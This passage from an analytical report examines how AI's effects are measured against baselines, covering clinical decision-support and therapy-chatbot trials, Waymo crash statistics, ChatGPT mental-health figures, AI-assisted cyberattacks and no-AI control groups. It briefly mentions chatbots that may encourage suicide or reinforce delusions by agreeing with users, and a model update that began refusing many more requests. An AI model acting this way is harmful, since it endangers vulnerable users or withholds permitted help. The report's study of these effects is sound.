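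The reviewing physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. This makes the error rates less reliable, but it should not favor either group because they didn't know which clinicians had used AI. A bigger concern is that they rated the notes rather than the care itself. If the tool prompts a clinician to write down a missing detail, the score improves even when the patient gets the same treatment. Errors fell most in history-taking, where this is most likely to happen.

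The reductions, including the 13% for treatment errors, are the combined effect of the AI and a management campaign. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors were only 4% lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then started coaching the clinicians who had AI and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Penda could have tested the campaign separately, because its software also recorded the alerts that control clinicians would have seen. Managers could have used those records to coach a third group that saw no alerts during visits.

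The baseline was also stronger than typical Kenyan primary care. An older automatic reminder system and other improvements had already raised Penda's adherence to clinical guidelines from the national level of 40% to more than 90%. Clinicians had also used an earlier version of AI Consult in about 60% of visits, so some in the control group may have kept habits they learned from it. Both probably left less for the new tool to improve.

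Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but fewer than 40% answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

#### The trial that measured patient outcomes

A second trial at Penda ran from April to July 2025 and followed patients for 14 days. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

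These raw figures slightly favor the control group, but the trial's main analysis, which adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, favors AI. Its odds ratio is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment matters because the two groups were split differently between clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw figures make the AI look worse than it is.

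The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and results in 14 of the 16 clinics were in the same direction. But the raw odds ratio is about 1.08, so the apparent benefit depends entirely on the adjustment. In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large benefit or a large increase in failures is unlikely, but the trial does not establish whether there is a small benefit or none.

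The tool again improved the notes. A panel of experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with AI were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Better decisions may still have had little effect on treatment failure because most patients recover anyway. For example, if treatment errors caused a quarter of all failures and AI prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 19.35. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that difference would take about 700,000 patients in each group.

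Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The panel rated about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, and the panel thought their response was justified in just 28.4% of cases. The researchers offered no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike Penda's managers in the earlier study. A trial with more coaching might have found a larger effect, but it would have been weaker evidence of what happens when a clinic simply installs the software.

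Two weeks may also be too short to detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credited AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Missing it might not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days, even though it could have mattered enormously to the child. Her story is evidence that the tool can help in this way, but not of how often it does or how often a bad alert misleads another clinician.

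### A therapy chatbot and a waiting list

Many people with depression or anxiety have no clinician. Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, offers them something like therapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025) describes a trial with 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

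According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. These figures are changes within the Therabot group, not differences from the waiting-list control group. Dartmouth says the 19% reduction significantly exceeded the change in the control group, but doesn't give the control group's figures.

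People often sign up for a treatment when they feel especially bad, and many then improve without it. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, with no control group. Their depression scores improved by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person.)

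*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much of this improvement might have happened anyway. Across the 333 psychotherapy trials it collected, people on waiting lists improved by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, and people who received usual care improved by 0.64. If the chatbot's users would have improved by the same amounts without it, its effect would be 0.56 compared with a waiting list, but only 0.29 compared with usual care. This calculation is rough because the patients and measurements differed, but it shows that a before-and-after figure alone is weak evidence of a chatbot's effect.

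#### Why waiting lists flatter treatments

Psychotherapy looks more effective when it is compared with a waiting list than with usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues found an average effect of 0.95 in trials that used waiting lists and 0.63 in trials that used usual care. The gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between the trials. It seems to come mainly from the control groups, because people on waiting lists improved less than people receiving usual care. People in therapy improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial.

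Usual care can include real treatment, such as antidepressants, so some of the gap is expected. But a waiting list may also keep people from improving, because those who expect therapy in two months may put off changing their habits or looking for help elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that being put on a waiting list is worse than being offered no treatment. *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014) combined trials with different control groups (a nocebo does harm through people's expectations). People on waiting lists did worse than people offered no treatment, according to R-bloggers' *Some exploratory evidence that wait-list conditions may act as a nocebo*, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide, from 1.3 to 5.7. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness*, an analysis of school programs, found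 a similar difference for children at higher risk of anxiety. Both analyses compare groups from different trials, so other differences between the trials could explain part of the result.

Waiting-list control groups are realistic in that many patients are waiting for a therapist, but patients on a real waiting list may wait much longer than trial participants and are usually free to try an app or another clinic in the meantime. The control group in a trial typically knows that the new treatment is coming soon. The trial therefore measures the benefit of having the chatbot now rather than in a few weeks, which may be larger than the benefit of having it compared with never hearing of it.

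In *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*, Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues recommend weak controls only for the early stages of testing. By that standard, a waiting list was a reasonable choice for Therabot's first trial. But a comparison with a waiting list only weakly supports the claim by Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, that the results are comparable to the best outpatient therapy. The trial had no group with a human therapist, so his claim relies on other studies with different patients.

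### Control groups that get something too

An active control gives the comparison group a different treatment, which ideally takes a similar amount of time and raises similar expectations. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy app from the company Limbic with a digital workbook that taught the same exercises. In the study, 540 American adults used one or the other for six weeks. The app group opened their program 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but anxiety and depression improved by similar amounts in both groups. A company that tested the app only against a waiting list might have credited the AI with benefits that came from the exercises.

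People who chose the app's guided sessions did better than others, but they may simply have been more motivated. Limbic's researchers treat the result as a lead for further study.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot designed for therapy against two baselines in the same trial. Over three weeks, 44 people used the therapy chatbot, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about their problems, and 43 used neither. On one of two depression scales, the therapy chatbot group did better than the untreated group by 0.47 standard deviations, and the ChatGPT group did better than the untreated group by 0.44. There were no significant differences on the other depression scale, anxiety or well-being. The therapy chatbot looks moderately useful compared with no treatment, but there is no sign that its special design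 made it more effective than ChatGPT. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a moderate advantage over ChatGPT.

The group with no treatment was also a waiting list in practice, because everyone got access to the therapy chatbot after three weeks.

The largest of these trials tested automatic feedback rather than a chatbot. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa et al., 2026) assigned 1,187 Japanese adults to an online therapy course with AI feedback, the same course with only neutral replies such as "uh-huh", or a waiting list. People in the two course groups didn't know which version they had. AI feedback made them somewhat more likely to keep taking part each week, but average depression scores did not differ significantly between any of the three groups. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list therefore doesn't guarantee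 a good result, especially when many participants stop using the treatment.

PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* describes a trial with a more impressive effect, in which 336 students used an AI platform called Kai for 12 weeks. Three months later, they still had less anxiety and depression than the control group, and greater well-being than students who had received face-to-face therapy, ReachMD reports. This doesn't show that software is generally better than a therapist, because Kai's users could turn to it every day, and a fair comparison would depend on how much therapy the other students had and how well their therapists delivered it. Kai also passes urgent cases to people, so the trial is a poor guide to how an AI would do alone.

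### Whether imperfect AI is better than no care

Jacobson's main argument for Therabot is that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries, and that people who seek it wait more than three months on average. For people who are untreated or waiting, a chatbot can be useful even if it is worse than a good therapist, as long as it helps more than it harms.

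The argument is weaker where people already receive care but the care is poor. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. For those patients, the relevant comparison is between clinicians with and without AI, or between AI and spending the same money on training. The Devex opinion article *Africa's AI health moment is here* expresses hope that AI can bridge the gap in African primary care, but questions whether its supporters are being honest about how much remains to be done.

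Critics can reply that some users might have seen a therapist if they hadn't had a chatbot, or gone to a doctor sooner if it hadn't reassured them. Suppose a chatbot raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points compared with nothing, and therapy raises it by 30. Each person who uses the chatbot instead of therapy then loses 20 points, so the chatbot does more harm than good if more than a third of its users would otherwise have had therapy and the rest would have had nothing. Persuading some users to see a therapist for the first time would raise that threshold.

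We can learn little about these shares from the trials of therapy chatbots. McFadyen and colleagues excluded people who were already in therapy, and Kuta and colleagues excluded people who were receiving psychiatric treatment. These exclusions make it easier to isolate the chatbot's effect, but they remove many of the people who might have replaced a therapist with a chatbot. McFadyen and colleagues also excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves, for whom a delay could be most dangerous.

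Researchers also supervised the chatbot in Therabot's trial, checking conversations and standing ready to step in if a participant became suicidal or the chatbot gave bad advice. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, says that no generative AI is ready to work fully on its own in mental health. If the chatbot needs supervision to be safe, the shortage of clinicians to supervise it limits how many people it can serve. An unsupervised version might still be better than no treatment, but the trial did not test one.

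AI could displace care inside a clinic as well, if clinicians lose skills they no longer practice. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. After AI became routine, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may explain the drop. If the loss of skill is real, AI is weakening the baseline for later trials, as it may be weakening web search.

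A better trial would offer a chatbot to a random half of the people on a real waiting list and leave everyone free to seek other care. Researchers would follow both groups through their medical records for at least a year and compare symptoms, how soon people first saw a clinician, how many gave up their place on the list, and how many needed emergency care. If people offered the chatbot recovered more often and saw clinicians just as soon, there would be much less reason to worry about delay. The critics would be right if those people felt better after a month but reached treatment later and were sicker after a year.

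A third group should receive something else the same money could buy, such as a workbook or a few sessions with a counselor. The AI in Penda's second trial cost about four cents per patient to run, which would buy very little of a clinician's time, but supervision and coaching would add to that cost. Measuring suicides and other rare harms would require data on far more patients, probably from national health records. Researchers could also introduce the AI to districts in random order to see whether health services that adopt it later hire fewer clinicians.

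## Records from deployed systems: driverless cars, mental health and cyberattacks

Some harms are too rare for trials like these to measure. Analysts can instead count the harms that happen while people use an AI system, and compare the count with what a historical or population rate would predict:

Expected harms = baseline rate × amount of use

Reduction = 1 − (observed harms / expected harms)

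This comparison is observational because nobody assigns people to the system at random. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a driverless fleet has 10 in 5 million miles. At the human rate, the fleet would have had 20, so the reduction is 50% if the human drivers faced similar roads and weather.

Driverless cars are the most developed case, because American states have long recorded both crashes and miles driven.

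### How Waymo builds a human crash rate

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone, 357 more in which an airbag deployed, and 55 more that caused a serious injury or death. By this estimate, Waymo had 82%, 82% and 95% fewer of these crashes, respectively.

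The numbers imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 serious ones where they would have had 58. If we treat the human rates as exact, the 95% confidence intervals for the reduction are roughly 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones, which is wider because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and sets a case aside as "unknown" until it gets the report, so a few late reports could change the estimate. With five serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 91%.

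The human crash rate, which Waymo has to construct, is a bigger problem than chance. Waymo starts with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways because it has driven few miles on them. Crash rates also vary within a county, so Waymo weights each area's human crash rate by the share of its own miles driven there. If Waymo drives half its miles downtown, the downtown rate gets half the weight.

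The table shows how much the location matters. It gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its cars do better in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but most of the gap between the 90% and 65% reductions comes from differences in the human rate. If Waymo had compared its San Francisco cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the reduction would have been 66%.

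Another adjustment accounts for crashes that people don't report to the police. Driverless car companies must tell the US road safety regulator about any contact that causes damage or injury, however slight. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Police records contain few crashes this minor and also miss about 32% of the crashes that injure someone. Waymo therefore divides the police-reported injury rate by 0.68. Without this step, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, so the figure for these five areas could be higher or lower.

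Waymo doesn't correct the human rates of airbag deployments or serious injuries for missing reports, because it has no comparable estimate of how many are missing. This probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Airbag deployments also help check whether empty cars explain Waymo's lower injury rate. A driverless taxi between passengers has nobody inside to get hurt, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no better, but its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the benefit.

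Results can vary considerably with the severity of the crashes counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million miles by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Injury crashes are the better measure of harm, but minor crashes are more common, so they would show a difference sooner.

An analyst can also go wrong by counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison, and using 1.9 would understate the human crash rate by over 40%.

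*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how different the result can look without this kind of matching. It divides the number of driverless-car incidents by miles driven in California and gets 1.67 per million miles, not far below the national rate for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the incidents include near misses and software faults, and some happened outside California, so the count doesn't match the miles it is divided by. The paper itself advises caution about this comparison, which is no reason to doubt Waymo's much larger reduction in injuries.

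### A sober driver, a newer car or a taxi driver

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is slightly more than the fourfold or fivefold margin that people asked for in the 2018 survey, but the human average includes people who are drunk, texting or asleep. Waymo also tests how well its software avoids collisions against a model of a sober, attentive driver, whom it calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It can't turn the model into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human average, so an attentive driver would need to crash less than a fifth as often as average to match Waymo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impaired or distracted people drive 10% of all miles but have half of the injury crashes. Everyone else would then crash 56% as often as the average driver, and Waymo's reduction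 compared with them would be 68% instead of 82%.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to people driving recent models, many of which had features such as automatic braking.

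The change of baseline makes little difference to Waymo's result, but it implies that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. Their owners may also be more careful drivers, so the newer cars' technology might not explain the whole difference. A city could reduce injuries somewhat with newer ordinary cars, though much less than with cars as safe as Waymo's.

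A taxi passenger might reasonably want to know how driverless cars compare with human taxi drivers. The same paper mentions a study by Chen and Shladover that compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo says no public data would support such a comparison across a wide range of crash outcomes.

Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, so their trips don't replace human driving. At 18% of the human rate, Waymo reduces injury crashes if more than 18% of its miles, including the empty ones between passengers, replace miles that an average human would have driven. Waymo argues that its service could only increase crashes overall if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. That isn't quite right, because if nearly all its trips replaced bus rides, it would add crashes however little it raised total driving. Its conclusion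 is probably still right, since it seems likely that enough of its passengers would otherwise have gone by car to meet the 18% threshold.

### Deaths and other gaps in the record

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference in deaths alone. If human drivers on similar streets have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round number close to the national death rate, they would be expected to have 2.7 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even no fatal crashes over that distance would be weak evidence that Waymo is safer, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 7% of the time. Waymo would need to drive about 370 million miles without a fatal crash for the 95% interval to exclude the human rate, and more if it had any.

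A system that prevented nearly all serious injuries would probably prevent deaths as well. Waymo's cars remove the risk of a driver who is drunk or looking at a phone, and Waymo designs them to obey speed limits. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations only test the software in crashes that humans had, so they could miss fatal mistakes that only software would make.

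The crash comparison also covers only surface streets in places with almost no snow, so it would be a poor guide to winter driving in a city like Minneapolis. It doesn't adjust for the time of day either, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

Journalists have objected to what the crash counts leave out. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such incidents rarely appear in the federal crash data, so the objection is fair against any claim that Waymo's percentages measure everything that matters for safety. But human drivers also block ambulances, and without knowing how often, we can't tell whether Waymo makes such delays more common. A fire department might still prefer a fixed rule to a comparison with human drivers, such as a requirement that its crews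 can move a stopped car within seconds.

Waymo supplies its own mileage, and its researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed papers. One of these, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports. But the company publishes its data, and the crash reports are on file with the regulator, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

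*Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check on the result without using Waymo's mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars from 2021 to 2024. If one type of crash falls by more than crashes overall, its share of the total must fall, and the paper's findings match those of the mileage studies on which types fell most. In Waymo's latest figures, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up 8% of its injury crashes, compared with 39% for human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48%, compared with 17%. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the figures don't show how many of these were other drivers running into the back of a Waymo. The check can't confirm the 82%, since a fleet that crashed twice as often could have the same mix.

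### Suicide and delusions among chatbot users

Conversations about suicide have no standard measure of exposure comparable to miles driven, and there is no record of what people would have done without a chatbot. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the 0.07% figure to 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people. The 0.15% figure would mean 1.2 million.

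Windows Central misdescribes the 560,000 as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI's count could include someone in a manic episode who was asking for help with a business plan.

OpenAI's percentages are all lower than rates in the general population, but this may not mean that its users have better mental health. In US national surveys, about 5% of adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% say they made a plan. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 1 in 300 people has schizophrenia, one of several conditions that cause psychosis.

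OpenAI's weekly share can't be compared directly with the survey's yearly one. The yearly share of ChatGPT users showing signs of suicidal planning would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week. The survey figure lies between these extremes, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT users are more or less likely than other people to plan suicide. The methods also differ. A survey asks every respondent directly, while OpenAI looks for signs in what people type, and many who are planning suicide never mention it to a chatbot.

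A better match would still not show the chatbot's effect. People may talk to ChatGPT because they are already in despair, which would raise the rate among its users even if it helped them. If the chatbot prevented 200 suicide attempts among the 1.2 million people in one week and caused 100 others, OpenAI's published share would be the same as if it had prevented 100 and caused 200.

Families have sued OpenAI over the deaths of people who discussed suicide with ChatGPT, and the transcripts can show in detail what it told them. If it encouraged someone to die by suicide or discouraged them from getting help, that is a serious failure by any fixed standard, and a court may find that it contributed to the death. But lawsuits can't show whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent. The relatives of someone who died have a reason to publish the transcript, while a person who decided to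 live after a conversation may never tell anyone about it.

With this many users, many suicides will also follow a conversation with ChatGPT by coincidence. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT affected nobody's risk and its 800 million weekly users died at that rate, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide every week. Some would have talked to ChatGPT about suicide beforehand. Counting such cases therefore doesn't show how ChatGPT affects suicide risk, though reading the conversations may reveal a lot about its faults.

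Cause and effect are even harder to separate for delusions. A chatbot that agrees with everything could strengthen a false belief, but talking to a chatbot all night can also be an early symptom of mania. In either case, a study comparing newly admitted psychosis patients to similar people who weren't ill would probably find heavier chatbot use among the patients. To tell these apart, researchers would need records of use from well before the first symptoms.

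OpenAI says that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and made responses that fell short of its standards 65 to 80% less common. The baseline is its own earlier model, so the figure doesn't show how users fare compared with people who have no chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* adds that the company made its mental health tests deliberately difficult and that their error rates don't represent average use. Multiplying those rates by 1.2 million therefore wouldn't show how many people received a bad answer.

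A trial like Therabot's would need to follow nearly 5 million people in each group for a year to detect a 20% change in a yearly suicide rate of 9 per 100,000. Only a national health service or a company with hundreds of millions of users could attempt this. To test whether each new safeguard helps, a company could introduce it to countries or groups of users in random order and ask health authorities to compare emergency visits for self-harm, which are much more common than deaths. It would be harder to test whether people would be better off without the chatbot, because they can switch to another one.

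### Japan's surge in data breaches

For cyberattacks, the usual baseline is the same count from an earlier date. In October 2026, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published monthly reports of personal data leaked through unauthorized access (*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, 2026).

| Month (2026) | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
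| September | 303 |
| October 1–16 | 830 |

Reports averaged fewer than 6 a day in the spring months and 52 a day in early October, about nine times as many. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI. The commission's table sorts the reports by how many people each breach affected and does not list the attackers' tools.

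The table counts reports, not attacks, and one attack can produce several reports. If someone breaks into a contractor that holds a company's customer data, both the contractor and the company may report it. An attack on a cloud service with many clients can produce far more. On November 13, an attack on one such service, KARTE, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies had filed a report, the attack would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

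This kind of distortion appears in JIPDEC's *2024年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2025), which covers companies that hold a Japanese privacy certificate. Their reports of unauthorized access fell from 670 to 346 in a year, but many of the 670 had come from companies that used the same system. Without those cases, the two years were about equal.

Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) shows a smaller rise, with 193 incidents in all of October, 138% more than in September. That is about 2.4 times as many, whereas the commission's daily average rose fivefold between September and early October. Since both counts rose sharply, duplicate reports are unlikely to explain the whole surge, but they could explain much of the difference between the two increases.

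News of other companies' breaches may also have prompted some companies to check their own systems. Companies must report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the October figures include attacks that began earlier. Reporting did not generally increase the year before, though. *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* shows that reports of all kinds of breach fell from 21,007 to 19,417.

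Analysts could use breaches that hackers don't cause to check whether attacks increased or companies just reported more of them. Most incidents at JIPDEC's companies involve letters or emails sent to the wrong person. If reports of misdirected mail also jumped in October, companies had probably become more willing to report. If those reports stayed level while hacking reports rose ninefold, attacks must have increased. AI would still be only one possible cause, since a newly discovered flaw in widely used software could produce the same pattern.

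### Faster attacks that are not new

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has better evidence about the attackers' tools, because its staff investigate incidents. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models carry out much of an attack by themselves. Security teams originally used these programs to test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

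According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the centre had seen.

AI can make old methods of cyberattack far more damaging because software can run them cheaply and around the clock. In the terms Murray and colleagues use, this is mostly volume uplift. Suppose an attacker used to try 100 companies a month and got into 2 of them. With software that tries 1,000 a month and succeeds at the same rate, the attacker gets into 20. An assessment that looked only for new kinds of attack would miss this increase and put the marginal risk close to zero.

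AI-assisted attacks can increase without a rise in total attacks if criminals who used to work by hand start using AI. Three weeks before it described the marked rise, the NCSC warned in its annual report of an unprecedented increase in incidents to come. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts at that point had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws that software companies were finding. Both statements could be true if many attackers had switched to AI before the total number of attacks changed much. The evidence may also have become clearer during November.

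The NCSC says the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so investigators may notice AI-assisted attacks more often than quiet attacks by skilled people. That would exaggerate AI's share. If later tools are stealthier, the recorded share could fall while the real share rises.

Security companies' workloads are another indicator, though a rough one. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some companies are turning away clients because they can't keep up with attacks they attribute to AI, but that not all companies agree. Demand for their help can also rise because clients are worried.

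To estimate how many attacks AI has added, investigators would need to record the tools used in each attack, count an attack on a shared service only once, and keep counting attacks that don't involve AI. If attacks without AI fell by as much as AI-assisted attacks rose, attackers would mostly have changed their methods. If attacks without AI stayed level, most of the AI-assisted attacks would probably be additional.

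## Why a no-AI control group is hard to keep

A randomized trial avoids the guesswork that crash records and breach reports require, but only if its control group does its work without AI. This was easy to arrange when people had to seek out a chatbot, but it is much harder now that search engines and code editors include AI and many people are used to working with it.

### What goes wrong in these studies

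In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who discussed 16 studies. The studies had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The paper sorts the difficulties the researchers described by the kind of error each can cause. A problem with internal validity makes a study's estimate of the effect on its own participants wrong. A problem with external validity leaves that estimate correct but misleading about other people or later years. A problem with construct validity means the study measured something other than what its readers think it measured.

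Construct validity is weaker when studies define their control groups differently. Some allow only a basic internet search, while others allow specialized software or help from human experts. The same model could have a large effect in the first kind of study and none in the second. Several interviewees wanted standard sets of permitted tools for common settings, and a statement in each study of which tool or way of working AI replaces.

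Contamination, where people in the control group use AI anyway, threatens a trial's internal validity. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group's success rate rises to 45%, and the estimated effect shrinks from 20 points to 15. In a trial of a dangerous ability, the smaller estimate makes the model look safer than it is.

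Researchers can block chatbots, hand out restricted laptops and keep the two groups apart so that they don't share methods. Some let participants admit to cheating at the end without a penalty. Removing the cheaters from the data is risky. If most of them cheated because they were struggling, the remaining control group is unusually able, which hides even more of the effect. It can be better to keep everyone and divide the 15-point difference by 0.75, the gap between the groups in the share of people using AI. This gives the true effect of 20 points if everyone in the AI group used AI and it helped the cheaters as much as it helped others. Payment for good results makes participants try harder but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

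Developers can also change a model during a study without telling anyone. While planning an experiment, one team noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If some participants use one version and some another, the trial can't estimate the effect of a single treatment. An update that reaches everyone at once is less of a problem, because the trial then measures the effect of access to a changing product. Researchers can avoid the problem if developers guarantee them a fixed version.

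People's skill with AI also varies, and it keeps growing. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed six months later. In a small trial, one group can easily end up with more of the skilled users. Researchers can measure skill beforehand and randomize within each level, or train everyone, as Active Site did. Training doesn't improve external validity if the question is what people will achieve after years of practice. Another interviewee complained that readers often confuse that question with what people can do today.

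Participants nearly always know whether they have AI, so the measured effect includes the influence of their enthusiasm or disappointment. Researchers can hide group assignments from graders, but they can hide them from participants only when both groups receive something similar, as in a Japanese therapy course that gave some people AI feedback and others neutral replies. Expectations aren't always a source of error, though, because real users have them too.

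The people researchers most want to study often won't take part, and this may be the hardest problem to fix. Seven of the 16 studies concerned worst-case misuse, but nobody can recruit real attackers, so students and professionals with different motives and resources take their place. Legitimate experts can also be hard to recruit, and one researcher tested law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. A company introducing a new tool in stages could let researchers compare customers who get it early with those who get it later, which would solve the problem for lawyers but not for attackers.

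These interviews help identify what can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Ten of the 16 interviewees had worked on only one such study, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

### METR's two trials with programmers

METR's experience shows how quickly a no-AI control condition can become unworkable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. They had worked on the same open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one, so everyone worked both with and without AI.

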